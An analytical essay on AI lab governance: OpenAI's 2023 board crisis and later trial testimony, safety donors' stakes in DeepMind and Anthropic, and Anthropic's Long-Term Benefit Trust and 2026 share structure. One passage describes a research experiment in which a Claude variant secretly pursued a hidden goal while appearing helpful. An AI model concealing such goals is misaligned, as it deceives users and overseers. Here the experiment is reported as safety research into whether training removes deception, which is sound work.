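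That same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that none of the other directors seemed opposed, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled OpenAI's executives telling the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

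Toner's reported answer was defensible for a director of a charity that had a stated duty to humanity and did not exist to keep a company alive. But to employees who had spent years building that company, it was a good reason to want a different board. Sutskever disagreed with her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported his testimony that he signed the letter supporting Altman to try to save the company.

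Altman returned as chief executive within days. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the old board and choosing a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board.

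Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats. Altman rejoined in March 2024 along with three new directors (Howard, 2024, *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*). They were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI risk at OpenAI, testified that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

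### The depositions and the dispute over motives

Musk's lawyers played recorded depositions from Toner and McCauley to the jury in May 2026. Toner testified that Altman's dismissal had "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour that concerned his honesty and resistance to oversight. Her clearest example, reported by the Daily Journal, was that the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She had told the same story in an interview two years earlier, and said then that Altman could always produce an innocuous explanation for such things (Fortune, 2024).

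McCauley said she had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about a non-profit structure she thought could resist investor pressure. But the structure worked only if the executives kept the board informed, and Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour, and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. She also doubted that the non-profit was meaningfully overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

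Both women had voted to dismiss Altman and lost their seats as a result, so they had reason to defend the decision, and Musk's lawyers showed their evidence because it helped his case. Murati, who had no known connection to Open Philanthropy, supported them on the central point. In recorded testimony, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

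Murati's evidence is not fully independent of Sutskever's memo, because she was the source of much of it. Sutskever admitted that he had believed what she told him without checking it. The memo accused Altman of misrepresenting another executive's opinion about an internal safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. By 2025, Sutskever no longer claimed to know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Altman acknowledged a breakdown of trust with the board but testified that he had not tried to deceive it.

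On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle these issues. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

In 2023 some observers blamed the dismissal on the directors' beliefs about AI risk. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, complained about their "religion of 'effective altruism'" in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Toner rejected this explanation when she left the board. In a statement quoted by Futurism, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

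Khosla's explanation does not account for how the vote came about. Only two of the six directors, Toner and McCauley, had documented ties to effective altruism, too few to remove anyone. Sutskever brought the complaint, and D'Angelo, who had never publicly identified with the movement, probably asked him to document it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, but it concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

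Some evidence supports Khosla's view. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. Press accounts also described executives telling one another, shortly before the dismissal, that OpenAI needed to shed its associations with effective altruism. The directors may therefore have believed that the people most concerned about safety were about to lose their places. They also discussed handing OpenAI to Anthropic.

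The complaint about candour is better supported, because it came from people inside and outside the movement and matches the reason the board gave at the time. Beliefs about safety probably mattered more to what the directors did next. Someone who thinks a company's product could cause a catastrophe has a stronger reason to insist on honest information about it, and is also more willing to see the company fail.

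OpenAI's lawyers could also use Open Philanthropy's old connection with the board against Toner. At Sutskever's deposition, they asked about her past association with Open Philanthropy, its association with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to a founder of Anthropic. Sutskever knew only vaguely about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. No evidence has emerged that Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy took part in the decision to dismiss Altman.

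### Why the power to dismiss him failed

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and he held no shares he could use to resist them. But OpenAI needed its employees to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computing power, and the board could not compel either to do so.

The employees had a large financial interest in the outcome. TBPN Digest reports that investors were preparing to buy shares from staff at a valuation of $86 billion, and that nearly 800 employees stood to profit. A collapse would have cost them much of that money. Some may have had other reasons for signing the letter. Many employees admired Altman, and Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares. But the non-profit had paid its staff partly in shares whose value depended on the business, so a director willing to let the business fail for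 the sake of the mission was asking the staff to bear much of the financial loss.

Microsoft's offer to Altman and Brockman gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together, and threats of mass resignation often fail without that. Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion to OpenAI, including $10 billion in 2023, and supplied the computing power for its research and products. The columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Fortune (2023), observed that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, but "they have the money". If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept legal control of a lab with few researchers.

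The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. They had a 52-page memo but gave the public only one vague phrase. Their complaint was hard to summarise because it concerned many incidents that each had an innocent explanation, and publishing Murati's screenshots would have exposed her. But employees could not weigh evidence they had not seen, and Toner's example of the ChatGPT launch became widely known only in 2024.

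Because they acted in secret, the directors also could not prepare Microsoft or the staff for the decision. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He was the only one of the four with a large following inside the lab, so when he changed sides, the other three had little chance of persuading anyone there.

Open Philanthropy had no way to help the directors. OpenAI had received the last of its grant four years earlier, and the $13 billion from Microsoft was more than 400 times as large as that grant. A donor still paying a large part of OpenAI's budget might have offered the directors money to keep the lab going, but by 2023 no charitable donor could easily have replaced Microsoft.

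### Non-profit control after 2025

OpenAI at first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general objected, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns but left the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company's board.

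The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several commitments that go beyond the old arrangement. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to reduce a risk and halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on that board.

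The committee's power to halt a release could prove more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the old board used. Dismissing Altman threatened every employee's livelihood. Delaying one model would harm them much less, and the committee can do it without accusing anyone of dishonesty. It can also order smaller changes first.

However, the Foundation is not very independent of the company. The commitments require only two of its directors to stay off the company's board, so most can serve on both boards, and Taylor chairs both. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, noted that it would gain value as OpenAI succeeded. The Foundation plans to fund its charitable work from that stake, so holding back a product could cost it money.

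The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his doubts about how much the non-profit's formal power matters in practice. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thought the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors.

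OpenAI depends somewhat less on Microsoft than it did. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025). Employees' shares are still a source of pressure. Josh Achiam, a long-serving OpenAI researcher, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million.

The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and in 2017 he advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board and praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The Foundation's existing directors chose him, and no outside funder has a right to fill his seat.

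## Safety donors as shareholders in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, who both funded early alignment research, bought shares in DeepMind years before the OpenAI grant. Safety donors later bought shares in Anthropic, and those shares have risen so much that one couple's holding may now be worth nearly as much as the rest of their foundation's assets.

### DeepMind and the promised ethics board

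Thiel invested in DeepMind through his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, soon after the company began in 2010. DeepMind's founders had met him through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI, which Thiel also funded. Tallinn invested too and became a director. Both men held minority stakes until January 2014, when Google bought the company for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports.

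DeepMind's founders asked for safeguards before they sold the company to Google. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and the founders later said it had also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never named the board's members, so outsiders could not judge its work. DeepMind's leaders then spent several years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

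Google had made these promises to the people selling it DeepMind. After the sale, Tallinn and Thiel no longer had shares they could use to press for an effective ethics board. They lost their influence as owners when it would have been most useful, just as DeepMind gained access to Google's money and computers.

In a 2023 interview with Semafor, Tallinn said he had invested in AI companies hoping to steer them towards safety from the inside, but thought he had failed. He was glad that Anthropic put safety first but worried that founding another lab was a form of proliferation. A month earlier, he had signed an open letter, published by FLI, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

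Tallinn may be judging his influence on DeepMind too harshly, since by the end of 2016 it had more safety researchers than OpenAI or Google Brain. But DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis before he had any investors, and he might have hired the same people without Tallinn's encouragement.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

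Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in its Series A round, its first sale of shares to outside investors. Tallinn led the round. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charity concerned with the worst outcomes of new technologies.

The company was valued at $461 million according to Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, but at $623 million according to *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev. The lower figure may leave out the new money. Including it would raise that valuation to $585 million, much closer to the higher figure, and would mean the investors received about a fifth of the company.

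The Series A shareholders also had a representative on Anthropic's four-member board in mid-2023, according to Vox. He was Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance and had once run MIRI. An Open Philanthropy officer therefore sat on the board of a second frontier lab, this time in a seat attached to shares that Moskovitz and others had bought. The right to fill the seat was due to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust once Anthropic had met certain milestones.

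Anthropic raised $580 million in its next round, in April 2022. Of that, $500 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. At the reported valuation of $3 billion, FTX's investment bought roughly a sixth of the company, or a seventh if the valuation excluded the new money.

This much larger investment seems to have brought less formal influence than the Series A. The 2022 investors had no representative on the 2023 board, although Yasmin Razavi, who had led the next round for the venture capital firm Spark Capital, had a seat. Dario Amodei said in a 2025 interview that he had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. Outsiders did not know such terms when FTX collapsed in November 2022. One contributor to *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a discussion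 on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the shares might carry no votes and doubted that FTX's creditors would recover close to the full $500 million.

FTX's bankruptcy estate raised about $1.3 billion for creditors by selling its Anthropic stake in 2024, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on company filings, gives a price of $11.23 a share for the 2022 round. FTX's $500 million would have bought about 44.5 million shares at that price, so the estate received roughly $29 for each. New investors paid about $30 a share in early 2024, which suggests that the estate sold near the market price.

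At Anthropic's listing price in November 2026, the same stake would have been worth about $37 billion. Nobody could have counted on that in 2024, and people who had lost their savings in a fraud had good reason to want their money quickly. The sale also shows that a shareholder's original purpose does little to protect a lab, because a bankruptcy estate has to raise money for creditors and has no reason to prefer a buyer who cares about AI safety over one who offers a little more.

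Anthropic's listing price was $83 a share, and Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* puts the company's value at that price at about $1.5 trillion. This "fully diluted" figure counts shares that staff and others have a right to receive as well as those already issued, and it implies a total of about 18 billion shares. The $37 billion estimate for FTX's old stake implies that Anthropic had by then split each of its early shares into ten.

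Notice.co lists 48.6 million Series A shares at $2.57 each. After a ten-for-one split, they would be worth roughly $40 billion at the listing price, or $324 million for every $1 million invested in 2021, but would make up only about 2.7% of the company, down from a fifth. Each time Anthropic sold new shares to raise money, it diluted the existing holders, who then owned a smaller part of a much more valuable business.

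Tallinn's share of this is unknown. He told Äripäev that several funding rounds had considerably diluted his investment company Metaplanet's stake, and the newspaper noted that the size of his original stake had never been made public. It had estimated his fortune at €474 million in 2024. If he supplied even a tenth of the 2021 round and kept his shares, they were worth about $4 billion when Anthropic listed.

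Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, is another Anthropic investor (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*, 2026). Thiel stopped giving to alignment research long before Anthropic existed, so his firm's stake is better understood as ordinary venture capital.

### What Moskovitz and Tuna own

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India estimated the holding at $500 million in mid-November that year. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

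A $500 million holding is hard to reconcile with a 0.8% stake. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to around $350 billion in November. A $500 million holding would have been 0.27% of the company at the September valuation and 0.14% at the November one. A 0.8% stake would have been worth $1.5 billion in September and $2.8 billion in November.

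An upper bound can be well above the true figure, but Forbes may simply have used the shares' value when the couple gave them away and repeated it in November. In March 2025, around the time of the transfer, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and $500 million was 0.81% of that. Forbes was slow to update its figures for Anthropic's founders. Fortune (2026) noted in January that Forbes's estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder did not yet reflect the $350 billion valuation.

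Each reading gives a different value at the listing. The table shows what the holding would be worth if the couple's percentage had stayed the same, and then after dilution. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the new investors received about 8% of the company, and every existing holder's percentage fell by about a twelfth. The May 2026 round diluted existing holders by a further 7%, and the listing by about 7% more, counting the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately to Alphabet and other technology companies at the same time.

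| Reading of the estimate | Share of Anthropic at that time | Value at $1.5 trillion, no dilution | Value after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million at the November 2025 valuation ($350 billion) | 0.14% | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $500 million at the September 2025 valuation ($183 billion) | 0.27% | $4.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $500 million at the March 2025 valuation ($61.5 billion) | 0.81% | $12.2 billion | $8.7 billion |
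| 0.8% after the May 2026 round | 0.8% | $12 billion | $11.2 billion |

The last column is still slightly too high because it leaves out shares that Anthropic issued to its staff between rounds. However, the price rose to $97.17 by the end of the first day's trading, according to The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026), and using that price would add about 17% to every value in the table.

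The third row is the most plausible, because it explains both of Forbes's numbers. The size of the 2021 Series A round is some reason to think the true figure is lower. Just before the listing, all the Series A shares made up about 2.9% of Anthropic. The Business Times puts Schmidt's stake at around 1%. If he bought all of it in 2021 and Moskovitz held 0.8%, they took more than three-fifths of a round that Tallinn led. That is possible, but a lead investor usually takes a large share.

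Forbes has also overestimated Anthropic holdings before. In May 2026 it credited each founder with slightly more than 1.7% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $965B valuation creates 7 new AI billionaires worth $16.6B each*. By the time of the listing, each held roughly 1.4%, and dilution explains less than half of the difference.

The prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, suggests but does not confirm that the couple's vehicle kept its shares. It identifies only Amazon and Alphabet as large outside holders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and does not name investors who own less than 5% and are not selling. Asianet Newsable reports that existing holders planned to sell 23.6 million shares in the offering. The seven founders' sales, which Gulf News puts at about 3.38 million shares each, account for that whole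 amount.

It is not clear which charity owns the shares. Moskovitz said that they were "entirely in our foundation", which most people would take to mean Good Ventures. But the couple's spokesperson described the recipient only as a non-profit, in an account repeated in an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not mention Anthropic, but it groups private investments under general headings, so it could include the shares without naming them. If the filing covers 2024, it also predates the transfer.

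The difference between the top and bottom rows of the table matters a great deal to the couple's giving. In late 2025, Forbes India put Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. A $1.7 billion holding would be a useful addition to the foundation, while a $9 billion holding would nearly double its assets and leave almost half of the combined total dependent on one AI company's share price.

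### Helping a careful lab, or adding a competitor

The main argument for buying Anthropic's shares in 2021 was that it would help a careful company compete with its rivals. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a lab that put safety first. Co-founder Jared Kaplan defended building frontier models by telling Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the difficulty of experimenting on such models.

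One of the company's projects shows what he meant. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was building a version of its Claude model that secretly aimed to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to help the user. He wanted to test whether the usual method of training a model on human preferences would remove the deception. That experiment requires control over how the model is trained, which someone who can only send questions to a finished product doesn't have.

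Without safety donors' early money, Anthropic might still have found investors, but it would probably have grown more slowly. By April 2022 it had raised about $704 million in two rounds, led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried rather than by venture capital firms. Venture capitalists were still reluctant in 2023. Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo Ventures, recalled his firm's first investment as "a lonely time" when "almost nobody wanted to invest". Tuna likewise says the couple made their decision before it was obvious that the labs would make money.

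The strongest objection to these investments is that if the donors' money was important enough to establish a careful lab, it also helped establish another competitor in the race to build powerful AI. According to Vox, Anthropic hoped in 2023 to raise up to $5 billion and told potential investors that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". By May 2026 its valuation of $965 billion had passed OpenAI's $852 billion.

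Anthropic's defenders can answer that the race was already under way. By mid-2023 OpenAI had raised more than $11 billion and Anthropic $1.45 billion, and Google had enormous resources of its own. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had kept their money, OpenAI and Google would still have been competing, and Anthropic, whose founders worried most about safety, would have been weaker or would not have existed.

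This was a better answer in 2021 than it is now. A small lab that follows the leaders adds little competitive pressure and can do useful research on models somewhat behind the best, but a lab that has overtaken OpenAI in value forces its rivals to respond. The answer also depends on Anthropic remaining more careful than its rivals. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it has not, and accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, drifting steadily towards OpenAI's positions, and lobbying to kill or weaken regulation.

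Some evidence supports the original case for a careful lab at the frontier, which was partly that it could set an example. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and he urged other companies to follow Anthropic in doing so. A company far behind its rivals would have had a harder time getting them to listen. Whether the benefit of setting an example outweighs several years of extra competition depends mostly on how much that competition shortened the time available for safety research, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

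### Access to the company

Investors could also hope to receive information that the public does not, and to know the founders well enough to argue with them. Muehlhauser's board seat gave the Series A investors a formal channel for both. Sympathetic shareholders may also make it easier for managers to put safety ahead of profit. Daniela Amodei told Vox that Anthropic might not be the right company for investors who cared only about returns, and that it was open about this when raising money.

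Much of that influence has since gone. The Series A shareholders' seat was always due to pass to the trust, and later investors have put in far more money. According to Financial Express, the founders' special share also leaves holders of ordinary voting shares with a combined 49.9% of the votes. If Moskovitz and Tuna's vehicle owns 0.8% of the company, it has less than 1% of the votes.

Early investors may have influence beyond their formal votes, because founders listen to the people who trusted them early. Tallinn had this kind of influence at DeepMind, as well as a director's seat, and still concluded that he had failed to steer the companies he invested in.

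### Profits for safety work, and the motive they create

The financial argument for safety donors owning shares in AI labs is that they can sell at a profit and spend the money on safety research. The returns have been far higher than expected. If someone had put $30 million, the amount of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, into Anthropic's Series A and kept the shares, the shares would have been worth about $9.7 billion at the listing price.

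Such investments also work like insurance against rapid AI progress, because they tend to pay off when safety research most needs money. AI has advanced quickly, which has made Anthropic's shares very valuable and safety research more urgent. If progress had been slow, the shares would have been worth much less, but the field would also have had less use for the money.

The comparison with insurance is imperfect because buying a policy does not normally make the accident more likely. When a company sells new shares, it receives the buyer's money, and Anthropic spent its investors' money on building more powerful models. A donor who wanted only the insurance would have done better to buy from an existing shareholder, since that gives the company no new cash. This was difficult before the listing because Anthropic did not allow direct transfers of its shares, so outsiders had to use indirect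 arrangements. Now anyone can buy the shares on the stock market.

Timing is a further weakness, because the gains existed mostly on paper for five years while the technology they were meant to make safer moved ahead. Money that becomes available in 2027 comes too late for research that would have been useful in 2023, and donors cannot easily use it to hire experienced researchers if there are too few.

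A donor who owns part of a lab has a financial reason to avoid harming it, and might hesitate to fund a campaign for strict regulation or research that could embarrass the company. This can happen even if the donor is neither greedy nor aware of the motive. Organisations that depend on the donor may be cautious for the same reason, and critics have made that charge about evaluators supported by Moskovitz and Tuna's giving.

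Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved their shares partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", and that any significant profit would go back into philanthropy. The transfer addresses the accusation that they hope to enrich themselves, which was always weak because they have promised to give away most of their fortune. It does much less to remove the wider conflict of interest, because a foundation's plans, staff and grantees all benefit when its investments rise. If the foundation's Anthropic shares are worth $9 billion, a rule that cut the company's value by a third would leave it with $3 billion less for future grants. People who sincerely believe that those grants save lives could find that harder to accept than a personal loss.

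Selling the shares would remove the motive. The couple's vehicle could announce a schedule in advance and sell a fixed number each month, whatever the price, so that nobody could accuse it of trading on inside knowledge or waiting for good news. It might then miss further gains, as FTX's estate did. It would also lose the shares' protection against even faster AI progress, which gives a donor who expects very rapid advances a respectable reason not to sell.

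In that case the couple could at least publish the number of shares and name the charity that holds them, so that grantees and critics know how large a conflict of interest they are arguing about. Neither the prospectus nor Good Ventures' tax filing includes this information, and outside estimates of the stake's value range from less than $2 billion to more than $11 billion.

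## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first sale of shares in 2021. The committee was to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had corporate lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, then turned the committee into a trust. No safety funder has a right to choose the trustees. But all five original trustees had links to effective altruism or to organisations close to Open Philanthropy, so the Trust gave people with these links a formal role in controlling a frontier lab.

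### How the Trust works

The Trust elects directors through Class T stock, which Anthropic created for it in 2023. According to Morley and colleagues, the number of directors it could elect was to rise from one of Anthropic's five to two and then three. Each increase depended on time or on how much money Anthropic had raised, but the Trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and a gradual handover gave it time to correct mistakes. The board has since grown to seven seats.

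Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected new members themselves, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term and needs the others' support to continue, so a majority can drop a member for doing the job badly, but also for dissenting.

The trustees have no financial stake in the company and, according to Anthropic, are paid only for their time and service. They can therefore support a decision that costs shareholders billions without losing money themselves. The directors they elect can have a financial stake. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, one of the Trust's choices, has 9,410 shares through his stock awards. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in shares in the listing.

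Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if the expense would be clearly unreasonable. Delaware law allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its shares for long enough, to go to court to enforce the trust agreement. This gives them a remedy if the trustees ignore the Trust's purpose.

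Under the 2023 design, the trustees and the stockholders can agree to change the Trust. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", arguing that people rarely get such an experiment right the first time. The required supermajority rises as the Trust's power grows, but neither the company nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large it was.

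### Who the trustees have been

| First trustee | Job in 2023 | Link to safety funders or effective altruism | Left the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell | Still chair in October 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Ran a global health charity whose work GiveWell had recommended | January 2026 |
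| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | First director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy's money created | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | April 2024 |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy | January 2026 |

These links varied in strength and kind. Shah and Bahl came from global health, where GiveWell did most of its work, and Matheny came from national security and technology policy. Only Christiano had made his career in technical alignment research.

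Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) said only that Bahl and Robinson, who by then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, had "concluded their terms". Terms last one year, so they may have chosen to leave, or their colleagues may not have re-elected them. Both praised the company's leaders as they left, and there is no public sign of a quarrel.

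The newer trustees have come from other fields. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. Shah said that the Trust needed people who understood AI's effect on geopolitical competition. In July the Trust added Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banking crises. He was also to advise on Anthropic's research into AI's economic effects.

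Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he performed badly as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if the company can later offer them senior jobs, since trustees who hope for such an offer have a reason not to antagonise its executives. Requiring trustees to wait two years after leaving the Trust before working for Anthropic would reduce the problem.

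Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, joined in October. That brought the Trust to four members, with one seat empty. It has had at least one vacancy for almost all the time since Matheny left. The trustees cast the Class T vote as a unit, so they may be unable to act if the four split evenly.

### Slow use of its power

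The Trust was also slow to choose directors. The 2021 plan called for a first appointment in 2023, but by the spring of 2024 the trustees had not filled the seat that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had held for the Series A investors. In May 2024 they appointed their first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. Hastings joined a year later. In January 2026, when Shah thanked Bahl and Robinson for their work, he mentioned two directors, Kreps and Hastings.

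Some delay was reasonable, because finding a good director for an AI lab takes time and a bad choice could do lasting harm. But Anthropic grew quickly during those years, and the Trust could influence the board's votes only through directors it had appointed. An unfilled seat also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the trustees were using their independence.

Kreps and Hastings had built successful technology companies, but neither was known for work on AI safety. According to KSL, the board has since set up a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Neither is an AI researcher, but both have run large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before selling them.

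### The structure in the 2026 prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It divides the company's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
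| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1% applies to shareholder proposals and to the election of directors other than the Trust's. A majority of the seven founders in Founder LLC decides how to cast its vote, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Their percentage does not fall when Anthropic issues more shares. The arrangement will end only after most of the founders have gone. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

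According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz also described one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. Most accounts say simply that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors.

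The Trust itself gives the founders part of their influence over the seventh seat. Because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which means it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the seven founders, on the committee.

### A dispute over a dangerous model

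Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that the trustees believe could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model next month, before a competitor releases a similar one. The trustees want him to wait six months.

The trustees could ask for the test results and tell Amodei and the board why they disagreed, but they could not order him to delay a release. NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss him either. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the Trust can stop company decisions, but in the 2023 descriptions the trustees get only advance notice of certain major actions. Any power they have to stop a release therefore probably depends on the directors they choose.

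The decision may not even reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions. The directors could still take up the matter, since a board oversees the chief executive and can replace him. If all four of the Trust's directors agreed with the trustees, they could outvote the other three and delay the release.

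Those directors might disagree with the trustees, because they owe their duties to Anthropic rather than to the Trust and could honestly conclude that Amodei was right. The trustees could then replace the three directors whom they elect alone. But if the seventh director, whom the trustees had nominated, sided with Amodei, Amodei would still win by four votes to three, and a nominating committee controlled by the founders could block the trustees from removing that director.

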